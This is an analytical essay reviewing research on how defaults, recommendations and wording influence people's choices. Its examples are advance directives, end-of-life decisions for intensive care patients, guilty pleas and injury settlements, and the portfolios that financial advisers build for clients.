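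Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life. The study's design gives this some support. Patients knew from the consent form that chance would decide which directive they received, so they had less reason to read the X marking the default as advice. Crossing it out took seconds, so effort is also a less likely explanation for keeping it. But the 43% who rejected the life-extending default in favor of comfort evidently had a fairly firm preference.

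The telephone call is weaker evidence than it looks because patients who said nothing kept the directive they had signed, which made that directive the new default. To change it, they had to complete a new one, which in Pennsylvania requires two witnesses or a notary. A better test would have been to tell patients about the X before they signed, or to give them a blank form afterwards and ask them to choose again.

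The larger trial is *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), which Halpern also led. It used the same three kinds of form with 515 patients from 20 clinics in university health systems in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. About three quarters had cancer. This time the researchers followed the patients, for a median of 18 months. Their main worry was that a comfort default might leave patients with less time, so their main measure was hospital-free days, meaning days alive and out of the hospital.

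| | Comfort form | Standard form | Life-extending form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose comfort, 2013 trial | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| Chose comfort, 2020 trial | 64% | 49% | 38% |
| Chose comfort, 2020 trial, counting unreturned forms as "no" | 34% | 28% | 22% |
| Median hospital-free days, 2020 trial | 554 | 486 | 550 |

The effect on choices was smaller than before, at 26 points, but still clear. Hospital-free days were no worse with either default than with the standard form. For the comfort form, the data are compatible with anything from 10% fewer such days to 23% more. The forms also made no difference to quality of life, place of death, admissions to hospital or intensive care, or the cost of hospital care. Halpern told the newsletter that published *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020) that the team had expected comfort defaults to improve quality of life and reduce costs.

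A Chinese study suggests that the effect on choices isn't limited to Pennsylvania. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, gave similar forms to 179 people with advanced cancer, who knew that their answers would not affect their care. When life extension was pre-marked, 66% chose it, compared with 33% when comfort was pre-marked. However, the researchers also used two unmarked forms that differed only in which goal came first. Life extension was chosen by 58% when it was listed second and only 37% when it was listed first. Moving a goal down the list is unlikely to make it more popular, so this 21-point difference is probably due to chance, which can produce large differences between groups of about 43 people.

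### Why changing the form did not change the care

The simplest reason is that a real effect on care could easily have been too small for the 2020 trial to detect. Only 264 patients returned a valid directive. Across everyone in the study, the two pre-marked forms differed by 12 points, so the default changed the instructions of only about one patient in eight, which limits its effect on care even if doctors followed every directive exactly. A directive also applies only once a patient can no longer decide, and many patients will have made their own decisions until late in their illness.

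Doctors don't always follow written instructions either. Dreicer, summarizing a 2020 study from Washington State, reports that 38% of patients whose medical orders limited treatment still received aggressive care that conflicted with those orders. A clinician had signed the orders, so they should carry more weight in an emergency than a form a patient filled in at home. Unwritten wishes may be followed even less often. In *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation*, a study of people on dialysis, most of those who died had received fairly intensive care, whether they valued comfort or longer life. Most of the people surveyed had never documented their preferences.

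Recorded goals do seem to be associated with different care in some settings. Carpenter, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *Honoring Preferences*, examined the records of 18,163 veterans who had died. Of those with a recorded goal of comfort, 80% received hospice care, compared with 57% of those without one. But the goal had not been pre-marked for these veterans. Many of those with the goal were probably closer to death, or had discussed it with a clinician who then acted on it.

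Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) propose that people trust a choice less if it began as a default. They paired 1,706 people as imaginary patients and spouses. Some patients filled in a directive with the comfort option pre-marked, while others used a form with no defaults, and the spouses learned which form the patient had used. Both then imagined that the patient would die without life support but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter. The pre-marked form doubled the odds that a patient recorded a wish for comfort. It also raised by about 30% the odds that patients or spouses later overrode the recorded wish, but only when that wish matched the default.

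The spouses' reasoning is sensible, since an X that someone else put on the form is weaker evidence of what the patient wants. But it may not explain much of the 2020 result, because spouses in the experiment knew about the default, while real relatives and emergency doctors may not know or remember how a form looked before the patient signed it.

A default affects the patient more directly when it acts on the clinician. In *Meaningless Means #1*, a blog post on nudge research, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022) mention a medical study in which defaults had large effects on whether doctors prescribed generic drugs. If the prescribing software fills in the generic version and the doctor leaves it there, the pharmacy dispenses it. No surrogate or night-shift doctor has to find a form and decide whether to honor it. With a generic drug this is harmless and saves money. But the patient hears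 only the doctor's recommendation and has no way of knowing that a programmer's choice of default influenced it.

### The dispute over size

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results, with 73,675 participants, and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. In yes-or-no choices, the default changed the share choosing an option by about 27 percentage points, close to the 26 points in the larger directive trial. The effects varied widely. Forty-six were clearly positive, ten were indistinguishable from zero and two were negative.

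Publication bias can make averages like this too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this bias and found, if anything, that studies with large effects were missing. They warn that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

The argument became heated in 2022, after Mertens and colleagues reported an average effect size of 0.43 across 447 effects of nudges. A nudge changes how options appear but leaves all of them available. Examples include defaults, reminders and clearer labels. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied a statistical correction to the same data, and the average fell to 0.04. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022),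 one correction brought it to −0.01 and two others to 0.07 and 0.08.

Neither critique shows that defaults don't work. Maier and colleagues separately analyzed nudges that change the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults. Their corrected estimate for this group was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence for and against an effect was almost evenly balanced. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favored an effect by about three to one. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but they base this exception on the pooled analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't independent support.

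Simonsohn and colleagues object to averaging the effects of such different nudges. The largest effect in the Mertens data came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. The smallest effect of any food nudge came from moving vegetarian dishes to their own section of a menu. They argue that averaging the two doesn't help predict the effect of a third nudge, even after correcting for bias. They also suspect that some bias makes the average too low, because researchers rarely test defaults that everyone already expects to work.

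Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds a technical objection to the near-zero average. In the Mertens data, 91% of the estimates are positive. The correction methods assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, so an average near zero implies many harmful nudges whose results were never published. It is just as possible that most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. Replication Index's own method, applied only to the positive results, gives an average of 0.37. The objection is a good one, but the 0.37 is poor evidence that nudges work in general, because an average of positive results will nearly always be positive.

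The critics' general worry remains reasonable. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison in which nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in the complete records of two organizations that run such trials for governments. Stehlík (2025) reports in *Signal vs. Noise* that a later study combining 14 meta-analyses again found an average effect near zero after correction and could not identify where nudges reliably work.

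For advance directives, it makes more sense to rely on the trials themselves. Halpern's team published its plan for the 2020 trial before it had results, so it could not easily have withheld a disappointing one. However, one directive trial does seem to have gone unreported. It tested the three forms with 62 veterans in Philadelphia and ended in May 2015, according to the registry entry *Study of Default Options in Advance Directives*. A study that small would hardly have changed the overall picture.

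### Whether anyone should set the default

Defenders of defaults argue that even a blank form affects care. If a patient leaves it blank and then loses the ability to decide, relatives and doctors must choose for her, and hospitals tend to prolong life unless someone objects. Layout matters too. Halpern and colleagues note that Five Wishes, a widely used American directive, lists "I want to have life support" first in each of its scenarios. They argue that if some default is unavoidable, its designers should at least consider which one serves patients best. In their first trial, most patients chose comfort even on the standard form.

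That last step is weak. Although the standard form listed comfort first, slightly less than half of the patients who received it in the larger trial chose comfort. In the Chinese study, only 16% chose comfort on the unmarked form that listed it first. A majority in one clinic doesn't justify a default in another, and any default would still be wrong for a minority of patients. The mistakes are also unequal, because a doctor can withdraw life support that a patient turns out not to want but cannot reverse a death. But weeks of unwanted treatment are a serious harm too, and the patient may be unable to ask for it to stop.

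A form can instead require an answer. In *Active choice intervention increases advance directive completion* (2018), researchers required 642 new employees to complete a directive, confirm that they already had one or fill in a form to decline. Another 637 could skip the task, and fewer of them completed directives. Requiring an answer avoids steering anyone toward comfort or longer life, but it can't give people a preference they don't have, and asking them to think harder may not either. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, seriously ill hospital patients encouraged to deliberate made much the same choices as patients who had to answer on instinct. The patients' instincts may already have reflected their values, or a little deliberation may not bring people much closer to their values.

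Halpern and colleagues set two conditions for an ethical default: patients must know that there is a decision to make, and rejecting the default must be easy. Many people would add that the designer should disclose the default. Disclosure has little downside, because it seems to weaken defaults very little. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether they are told about the nudge.

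Disclosing a default doesn't weaken its effect, which may reassure designers but leaves patients with little protection against a bad default. A surgeon's admission of bias similarly failed to make patients warier of surgery. The content of the disclosure may matter. In experiments by Chew (2023), people who learned that the default differed from their own wishes became more interested in recording those wishes. Telling a patient that the hospital will try to restart her heart, when she has just said she wouldn't want that, gives her something to act on, which a general statement that forms have defaults does not.

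### What a signed directive shows

In the first trial, 77 of every 100 patients whose form preselected comfort care chose it, and about 43 would have done so even if the form had preselected life extension. By this rough estimate, a little over half of those who chose comfort on the comfort form would have chosen it on either form. The proportion in the 2020 trial is similar, at 59%. A patient who crossed out a preselected life-extending option to choose comfort has given much stronger evidence of that preference. A doctor deciding how much weight to give a directive should therefore find out which option, if any, was preselected.

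The other signatures still have some value. Some patients may have been close to indifferent, in which case either form would have served them about equally well. But they didn't necessarily delegate the decision, since a patient who never noticed the default can't have done so. Those who kept their choices after the telephone call came closer to delegating, because by then they knew that the form had an option already selected.

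People who sign the document may also not intend it to be final. Among Ye's patients, 81% said their family would have the right to decide, and only 16% said the family must follow the patient's choices. Relatives holding such a form have permission to depart from it, so their decision depends heavily on what doctors tell them, including how the doctors word the question about restarting the heart.

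## Doctors' recommendations to families in intensive care

Most intensive care patients need a surrogate. In *The Use of Informed Assent in Withholding Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in the ICU*, Curtis (2012) describes the family of Ms. Rose, a woman with advancing lung cancer. Her three sons and her daughter, all haggard, were meeting for the second time since doctors had put a breathing tube in her throat a week earlier. The tube was out, but she was still drifting in and out of consciousness.

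*Prevalence and predictors of shared decision-making in goals-of-care clinician-family meetings* (Fleming, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) analyzed recordings of 72 such meetings at seven American hospitals. All the patients had strokes, head injuries or other severe brain conditions. The meetings took place about a week after the patient entered intensive care and lasted 36 minutes on average. A senior doctor led about three quarters of them.

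A surrogate has to choose as the patient would have. If a daughter can't bear to lose her father but knows he would hate to live on machines, she is supposed to ask the doctors to turn them off. She relies on the doctor to tell her how likely he is to survive and what his life would then be like, so the doctor's opinion affects her decision even without a recommendation. Unlike the man with prostate cancer, who has some idea how he feels about incontinence pads, she has to judge somebody else's values, and if the doctor's guess differs from hers, she may not be sure that hers is better.

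### Whether families want a recommendation

In *Are physicians' recommendations to limit life support beneficial or burdensome?* (White, Evans and colleagues, 2009), 169 surrogates of intensive care patients in San Francisco watched two videos of a doctor talking to a patient's daughter. According to NEJM Clinician, the patient is 72 and has spent three weeks in intensive care with a stroke and failing lungs and kidneys. He has about a 90% chance of dying in the hospital. If he survives, he will never be independent again, and he once told his daughter that he wouldn't want that kind of life. In one video the doctor leaves the decision to her. In the other, according to Respiratory Therapy, the doctor says that her father would probably not have wanted to continue aggressive treatment.

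Of the surrogates, 56% preferred the video with the recommendation, 42% preferred the one without it, and 2% found both equally acceptable. The surrogates disagreed about whether doctors should give an opinion on a life-or-death decision at all, and about whether a recommendation would help or harm the decision, their relationship with the doctor, and the family's chances of avoiding regret. In *End-of-Life Advice Not Always Welcome*, White told ABC News that some doctors had assumed advice would ease relatives' guilt about allowing a patient to die. Curtis, then president of the American Thoracic Society, had expected almost all families to want a recommendation and said the study changed how he practiced.

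In the videos, the doctor had an unusually strong case for making a recommendation, because the advice matched what the father had already told his daughter. Even so, two in five surrogates didn't want the recommendation. When nobody knows what the patient wanted, families might welcome advice more, or they might find it more presumptuous.

For *An empirical study of surrogates' preferred level of control*, Johnson, Bautista and colleagues (2010) asked 230 surrogates about two hypothetical decisions, the choice of an antibiotic and the use of life support. Surrogates overwhelmingly left the antibiotic to the doctor. For life support, GeriPal reports that 55% wanted the final say, 40% wanted to share the decision and only 5% wanted the doctor to have final control. Heart patients in Toronto similarly distinguished finding the right answer from choosing between outcomes. A surrogate who wants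 the final say can still want to hear the doctor's recommendation.

### How often doctors make one

Brush, Rasinski and colleagues (2012), in *Recommendations to limit life support*, mailed a survey to 1,000 American critical care doctors and received 608 responses. Although 87% of respondents considered making recommendations part of their duty, only 22% said they always made one, and 11% said they rarely or never did. About two fifths thought a recommendation was appropriate only if the family asked for it.

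The survey included an imaginary case in which the researchers varied whether the surrogate wanted a recommendation and whether the doctor agreed with the surrogate's likely decision. When the surrogate wanted a recommendation and the doctor agreed, 91% of doctors would give one. When the surrogate did not want one, 29% would give it anyway if they agreed with the surrogate and 44% if they disagreed. Doctors were more willing to give unwanted advice when it might change the outcome, which is understandable, since a doctor who agrees has little reason to press the point. But a family who gets unwanted advice can therefore often infer that the doctor disagrees with them.

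The 2026 review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* argues that shared decisions in intensive care require clear recommendations consistent with the patient's values. Such recommendations seem to be rare. In *Clinician-Family Communication About Patients' Values and Preferences in Intensive Care Units*, Scheunemann, Ernecoff and colleagues (2019) found them in 20 of 244 recorded meetings (8.2%) about patients who were more likely than not to die in the hospital.

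| What happened in the meeting | Share of 244 meetings |
|---|---|
| Clinicians and family exchanged information about the patient's values or preferences | 68% |
| They discussed how those values applied to the decision | 44% |
| The family said what the patient would have chosen | 14% |
| A clinician made a recommendation based on the patient's values | 8% |

Surrogates' main role is to say what the patient would have chosen, but they did so in only one meeting in seven. Some may have done so at another meeting, since families often have several. The recordings are also old, dating from 2009 to 2012. Most of Fleming's are from 2019 to 2021, but the family's opinion about the treatment decision came up in only a third of them, even counting opinions that relatives volunteered.

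### What families hear before any recommendation

Doctors in intensive care often leave out comfort care when they present options, and families can't choose an option they haven't heard of. *Physicians' Own Beliefs on Goals of Care Influence Presentation of Comfort Care* (Tran, 2013) summarizes a study by Schenker and colleagues of 72 recorded meetings at two San Francisco hospitals. Doctors presented comfort care in 40 of them. In most of the other 32, they discussed only continuing intensive care without limits.

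Right after each meeting, the doctor rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they had believed beforehand that life support should be withheld or withdrawn. Each extra point raised the odds of presenting comfort care by 38%. By this estimate, a doctor who answered 8 had about seven times the odds of one who answered 2. None of the other doctor, patient or family characteristics the researchers examined predicted whether the doctor presented comfort care. Doctors who believed more strongly in withholding or withdrawing life support also mentioned more benefits of comfort care.

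Tran thinks these results are fairly predictable. A doctor who expects a patient to recover has little reason to bring up comfort care, and a doctor may also avoid the subject if the family has already asked to continue treatment. But 72% of the patients died in the hospital, all after life support was withdrawn. If each meeting concerned a different patient, about 52 patients died, and for at least 12 of them the doctor had not presented comfort care at the recorded meeting. Their families may have heard about it later. The doctor's belief may therefore affect both whether and when a family learns that stopping treatment is possible.

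Doctors may also think they have offered comfort care when they haven't. In *Physician Self-assessment of Shared Decision-making in Simulated Intensive Care Unit Family Meetings*, 25 intensive care doctors read transcripts of their own practice meetings and said they had offered comfort care. Colleagues who read the same transcripts found no offer in 15 and a clear offer in only one. One doctor had promised to keep the patient comfortable if he got worse, which a relative could easily take as a promise of good nursing during full treatment.

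In Amsterdam, doctors often made the decision before the family spoke. For *How doctors actually (do not) involve families in decisions*, Akkermans, Lamerichs and colleagues (2021) recorded 101 conversations about 36 patients, a third of them adults and the rest newborns and children. They identified 177 remarks or passages about the family's part in the decision. In 44% of these, the doctor announced a decision that the medical team had made or would make. In 17% the doctor proposed a decision, and in only 3% asked for the family's consent.

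Families mostly answered with "Mm mm" or a short confirmation, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the families agreed or even understood. When doctors did invite their views, most families gave them. No doctor asked a family how much say they wanted.

Dutch law doesn't require the family's input once treatment has become futile, and families have less authority in the Netherlands than in the United States. That makes the announcements less surprising, but the researchers had chosen cases in which the right decision was uncertain. Intensive care staff elsewhere describe a more equal process. In *Family centeredness of care*, a survey of units linked to the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, 65% of the 359 respondents said that families and staff share end-of-life decisions, and another 21% said that families make them. These are self-reports, and doctors generally rate their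 efforts to involve patients higher than observers do.

### The wording of the resuscitation question

There is little evidence on how much an explicit recommendation changes what surrogates decide. In White's study, surrogates said which conversation they preferred, but not what they would have decided after it. The closest experiments vary how a doctor words the question of whether to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the patient's heart stops. CPR involves forceful chest compressions, which can break ribs. An order not to attempt it is usually called DNR, for "do not resuscitate".

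Barnato and Arnold (2012), in *The Effect of Emotion and Physician Communication Behaviors on Surrogates' Life-Sustaining Treatment*, asked 256 people to imagine that their spouse or parent was on life support. The participants took part in an interactive video meeting with an actor playing the doctor, who gave the patient a 10% chance of leaving the hospital alive after CPR. The researchers randomly varied parts of the script. Widera, writing for GeriPal, describes the versions:

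| What the doctor did | Participants who chose CPR |
|---|---|
| Said that most families choose CPR | 64% |
| Said that most families choose DNR | 48% |
| Called the alternative "do not resuscitate" | 61% |
| Called the alternative "allow natural death" | 49% |
| Left out expressions of empathy | 59% |
| Included expressions of empathy | 53% |

The difference for empathy could be due to chance, but the other two probably aren't. A doctor who mentions what most families choose hints strongly at a choice without recommending it. The hint changed the choice of about 16 in 100 people, far fewer than the prostate cancer recommendations seemed to, though participants had no relationship with this doctor and nothing at stake.

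Other families' choices are also weak evidence of what this patient would want. Barnato and Arnold checked whether participants' choices matched what their spouse or parent would have decided. The hint about other families changed participants' choices, but none of the wordings made a match more or less likely.

Doctors use the same hint in practice. *Decision-making ethics in regards to life-sustaining interventions*, a study of 43 hospital admissions in French-speaking Switzerland, found five occasions when the doctor mentioned what other patients say about CPR. Doctors did this when the patient had no clear preference, or had one that might conflict with the medical recommendation.

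*Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR* (Inarimori and Maeda, 2026) reports Japanese experiments in which participants imagined that their elderly mother was in a coma and unlikely to improve. In the first, 53% of those who read that CPR might prolong her life slightly declined it, compared with 79% of those who read that it might make her suffer more. In the second, everyone read both statements, and between 73% and 76% declined, whichever statement came last. Leaving out the possible suffering seemed to make people choose CPR more often, but this comparison is between separate experiments, so differences between the participants could explain part of the effect.

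Inarimori and Maeda's third experiment doesn't support their further conclusion that describing death without CPR as "natural" makes people more willing to forgo CPR. Both versions of the experiment used the word, and the six-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

### Informed assent

Some doctors try to relieve families of the decision altogether. In informed assent, the doctor explains that a treatment is very unlikely to help, says that the plan is not to use it, and follows that plan unless the family objects. For CPR, this reverses the usual default in American hospitals.

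Batten, Weiss Goitiandia and colleagues (2026) interviewed 101 clinicians at three American academic hospitals for *Decision-Making Approaches Used to Limit Potentially Nonbeneficial Life-Prolonging Interventions*. One intensive care doctor tells relatives that chest compressions would not be reasonable, pauses, and then mentions that a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order could go in the chart. This doctor thinks even a recommendation is "sometimes too hard for families because it's their decision again". Another described a son who couldn't bring himself to agree to a DNR order for his mother, while her daughters wanted everything done. After watching her receive chest compressions and die, they said they hoped she hadn't suffered.

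Making these decisions can be a burden on families. *Shared Decision-Making With a Surrogate for Life-Sustaining Treatment of Critically Ill Patients*, a 2026 review plan, cites research in which about 19% of surrogates had moderate to severe long-term regret. But it isn't clear that a smaller role would help. In *Current status and influencing factors of decision conflict among surrogate decision-makers* (2026), relatives of patients with severe head injuries felt less conflicted about the decision the more they took part in it, though this may be because relatives who feel sure of themselves find it easier to take part.

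The main objection to informed assent is that it treats silence as permission. Most people in the survey by Adams and colleagues would not voice disagreement with a doctor even about their own treatment. A family worn out by weeks in the hospital may find disagreeing even harder. Under informed assent, the "Mm mm" of the Amsterdam families would have been enough for a doctor to go ahead. If the doctor has misjudged the patient's values, the mistake may go uncorrected.

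According to Batten and colleagues, professional guidance accepts informed assent as a shared decision only if the family knows the alternatives, understands that it is leaving the decision to the doctor, and can object. Much the same conditions distinguish delegation from acquiescence. *Practical approaches to the tasks of preserving autonomy and respecting vulnerability* (2025) accordingly reserves "informed assent" for people who agree to let the clinician decide, and uses "informed nondissent" when the clinician decides and then informs them.

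Most of the stated plans that clinicians described to Batten and colleagues didn't consistently meet those conditions. The clinicians described six ways in which doctors limit treatment:

| What the doctor does | Does the family hear about the treatment? | Can the family still choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the options, including less treatment | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends less treatment | Yes | Yes |
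| States a plan to limit treatment | Yes | If they object, though doctors don't always tell them they can |
| Says that the treatment is not on offer | Yes | No |
| Doesn't mention the treatment | No | No |
| Invokes a hospital policy to overrule the family | Yes | No |

Doctors can easily slip from stating a plan to refusing the treatment. Relias Media's *‘Informed Assent’ for CPR Is Reasonable Approach for Some Hospitalized Patients* gives doctors a script for explaining why CPR wouldn't help and then saying that it "is not going to be offered". They add that the team will reconsider if the patient improves, but the family is given no proposal to accept or reject.

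Leaving a treatment out of the conversation gives the family even less chance to respond. One hospital doctor admitted to sometimes not calling the kidney specialists because the one on duty might have offered the patient dialysis. Professional guidance allows doctors to omit a treatment without discussing it only if the treatment cannot achieve its intended effect, or sometimes if there is no time. But clinicians told Batten and colleagues about omitting treatments that had some chance of prolonging life.

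The doctors' reasons deserve some sympathy. One described a patient who spent days in restraints while staff tried to reach an agreement with the family. The interviews can't show how often doctors use each approach, but they do show that some families never get to accept or reject a recommendation.

Trials of informed assent are only beginning to provide evidence. Stapleton, Ford and colleagues (2022) report that most patients, families and doctors found the approach acceptable. In their pilot trial with outpatients, more patients who had an informed assent discussion than other patients switched from accepting CPR to a DNR order within two weeks. A larger trial in hospitals, which Tundra Space's *Communication During Hospitalization About Resuscitation Trial* lists as completed in December 2025, enrolled 182 patients. According to the University of Washington's *CHART* page, the trial aims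 partly to test whether informed assent leads to more DNR orders. An increase alone wouldn't show whether patients want the additional orders.

### When families object

It is hard to say how often families resist a doctor's recommendation. In Amsterdam they did so only occasionally, but open resistance probably understates disagreement. After the meetings that Fleming and colleagues recorded, the doctor and the surrogate separately estimated the patient's chance of leaving the hospital alive. In 60% of cases their estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points. Those surrogates may have misunderstood the doctor or not believed the prognosis. Meetings with larger differences also contained more elements of shared decision-making, perhaps because doctors work harder to involve families whose views differ from their own.

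In *Team-family conflicts over end-of-life decisions in ICU* (2023), 160 French intensive care doctors said conflicts with families arose mainly when relatives asked for treatment the doctors considered unreasonable. The doctors usually responded with further meetings and offers of psychological support, and seldom called in a mediator or a palliative care team. In most cases they put the decision on hold, at least temporarily. Families who object can therefore often delay the withdrawal of treatment, even if they don't change the doctor's mind.

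Some disagreements come from misunderstanding. *Conflict in intensive care units* (2026) points out that clinicians can misread what families believe, just as families can misread a prognosis. It cites an analysis of 249 recorded conversations. Surrogates raised religious or spiritual concerns in 16% of them, and clinicians usually changed the subject to medicine or acknowledged the concern without exploring it. A family hoping for a miracle may not want every treatment, and the doctor will only learn this by asking.

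Other doctors would rather not ask relatives for consent, in case they refuse. *Patient Information and Consent for Care in the Intensive Care Unit* (2023) warns that relatives who are asked may unwisely refuse treatment the patient needs, and that asking may be pointless if they don't know what the patient wanted. It adds that doctors don't always follow such refusals. These concerns are a good reason not to treat a relative's veto as absolute, but doctors can't find out whether a relative knows the patient's wishes without asking.

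The American clinicians described doctors responding very differently when families objected to limits on treatment. A social worker described a doctor who firmly tells families that he won't perform CPR, but is "very happy to back down" if they are upset. Another doctor's team told a family that it would not offer CPR and kept to that decision when the family objected. As a last resort, doctors can ask the hospital to overrule the family. In one case, a husband insisted on every possible treatment for his wife, who had been in intensive care for three months. The hospital gave him seven days to find somewhere else that would continue her dialysis. When he couldn't, the doctors stopped the dialysis and she died.

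Doctors rarely use these procedures, partly because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Even when they win the formal decision, staff may not follow it. A nurse described a patient with a DNR order that the ethics service had approved over objections. Whether staff would follow the order depended on which doctor was on duty, because attempting CPR was "the path of least resistance".

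## Clients of lawyers and financial advisers

Illness might explain why doctors' recommendations carry so much weight, since patients are often frightened or in pain and the families of intensive care patients are exhausted. Clients of lawyers and financial advisers are usually well, and many can take their business elsewhere. If these experts dominate their clients' decisions too, illness can't be the main reason.

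### Decisions that belong to the client

Under American legal ethics rules, the client chooses the goals and the lawyer handles most of the methods, much like the division in shared decision-making. Model Rule 1.2, which many states copy word for word, requires a lawyer to follow the client's decision on whether to settle a case (American Bar Association, *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021). In a criminal case the client also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

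Louisiana prosecutors charged Robert McCoy with murdering three members of his estranged wife's family. He insisted that he had been out of the state. His lawyer, Larry English, didn't believe him and told the jury that McCoy was the killer, although McCoy objected at every opportunity. English hoped to spare him the death penalty, but the jury imposed it.

In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that a lawyer is there to assist and that "an assistant, however expert, is still an assistant". The justices accepted that admitting guilt might have been McCoy's best chance of staying alive, but said a client may care more about something else, such as not confessing to killing his family.

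This protection depends on the client speaking up. In an earlier case, *Florida v. Nixon*, a lawyer also conceded his client's guilt, but the client had neither approved nor protested. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the lawyer had not overridden his client. As with informed assent in intensive care, the expert could go ahead because nobody objected.

### Advice on a guilty plea

Between 90 and 95% of American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas (Henderson and Levett, 2018, *Investigating Predictors of True and False Guilty Pleas*). Danial Williams pleaded guilty to a rape and murder in Norfolk, Virginia, although DNA evidence had excluded him. His lawyers thought a plea might be his best chance of avoiding the death penalty. He said they pushed him really hard, and "I pretty much gave up". The court recorded the plea as his own decision. He received a pardon in 2017.

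Henderson and Levett tested the effect of such advice on 199 students who believed they were in real trouble. Each student took a quiz alongside an actor posing as another student. In half the sessions, the actor asked for answers during a part they were supposed to do alone, and 91% of those students gave them. The experimenter then accused both of cheating, whether or not they had. The student could either admit to cheating, which meant losing the course credit for research participation and attending four weekend ethics classes, or go before a disciplinary committee.

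Most students first spoke by phone to a supposed student advocate, who was another actor. Chance determined what the advocate advised.

| The advocate's advice | Innocent students who admitted cheating | Guilty students who admitted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Go before the committee | 4% | 64% |
| Neutral information about both options | 47% | 55% |
| Accept the punishment | 58% | 91% |

The effect of the recommendation was 54 points for innocent students and 27 for guilty ones. Each group had only about 25 students, so both figures are rough, and the differences among guilty students could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Still, most innocent students advised to take the punishment confessed to something they hadn't done.

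The students could tell, to some extent, which advice suited them. Innocent students rejected advice to confess 42% of the time but advice to fight only 4% of the time, and guilty students mostly ignored advice to fight. Both groups knew whether they had cheated and the advocate didn't, which seems to have given them some independence.

Neutral information didn't protect innocent people. Of those who heard both sides, 47% confessed, which is not clearly different from the 35% who confessed with no advocate. An adviser who makes no recommendation may leave an innocent client worse off than one who says "fight this".

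The students' estimates of their chance of losing before the committee didn't vary with the advice, whereas people in the knee experiment came to think better of whichever treatment the doctor recommended. The students may therefore have followed the advice without being persuaded, but they gave their estimates after learning that the accusation was fake, so the evidence for this is weak. The advocate also gave reasons, calling the punishment "a good offer" or "not a good offer", and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the recommendation.

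These students had more at stake than people choosing imaginary drugs, which makes the experiment unusually realistic. But they faced weekend classes rather than prison, and their advice came from a stranger on the phone rather than a lawyer they had known for months.

Other experiments have had less consistent results. Henderson, Sutherland and Wilford (2023), in *Reject the Offer*, used computer simulations of a criminal case with 106 people in one study and 282 in another. In the larger study, people were more likely to plead guilty if their lawyer advised accepting the plea offer than if their lawyer advised rejecting it. The researchers also measured willingness to plead before the advice, and found that advice to reject the offer moved people further than advice to accept it, mainly because it changed the minds of people who had been inclined to plead guilty.

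In *Satisfaction, Legitimacy, and Guilty Pleas*, Lee, Jaynes and Ropp varied how the lawyer rated a plea offer. Henderson and colleagues report that guilty participants were less likely to accept an offer the lawyer called "bad" than one he called "average".

If advice to reject an offer has the larger effect, the lawyers who matter most are those willing to give it, and they may be scarce when the evidence is strong. Henderson and Levett cite a study in which defense lawyers read about a hypothetical case and tended to recommend a plea even against the client's wishes, especially when the evidence was strong. That may well be good advice. A study of young offenders is more worrying, because those who said their lawyer had befriended, deceived or threatened them were more likely to report having falsely pleaded guilty. But these are the offenders' own accounts, and someone who regrets a plea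 has a reason to blame the lawyer.

Lawyers usually warn that a defendant who turns down a plea offer risks a longer sentence. *A (Plea) Offer You Can Refuse*, a study of first offers in 23,000 Philadelphia felony cases, found that the offers defendants rejected were on average longer than the sentences they eventually received, even when they were convicted at trial. Refusing can therefore lead to a shorter sentence, and clients shouldn't treat the usual warning as certain. The study doesn't show that refusing is generally wise, because defendants probably reject the harshest offers.

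### Settling an injury claim

Most injury clients never see a courtroom either. The classic study is Douglas Rosenthal's 1974 book *Lawyer and Client: Who's in Charge?* As the legal scholar Flood (2008) explains, Rosenthal contrasted a traditional model, in which the lawyer takes control whatever the client wants, with a participatory one, in which the client helps decide. Rosenthal found that injury clients who took an active part tended to get better results. Active clients may also have had stronger claims or picked better lawyers, so participation may not deserve all the credit. (Many years later, after a court fight with his former law firm over money, Rosenthal said, "It's much harder being a client than being a lawyer.")

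Some firms leave their clients little to decide. *Sunlight and Settlement Mills* (Engstrom, 2011) describes high-volume injury firms that settle claims quickly for fairly standard sums. Their clients can refuse a settlement, but if people with different injuries and different needs for money end up with similar amounts, the outcome probably depends more on the firm's routine than on the clients' choices. The routine is fast and cheap, however, and it seems to reach people who might otherwise have received nothing.

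### Whose portfolio is it?

Unlike the legal studies, research on financial advice can draw on records of what clients actually did. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) analyzed data from four Canadian financial institutions on more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients. They mainly looked at the risky share, the proportion of a client's portfolio in stocks.

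How much risk to take is a preference-sensitive decision. It should depend on the client's age, income and tolerance for losses, and on when the client will need the money. Advisers take some account of these factors. The least risk-tolerant clients had 40% of their portfolios in stocks on average, and the most risk-tolerant had 80%. But the share in stocks still varied enormously among clients with the same traits.

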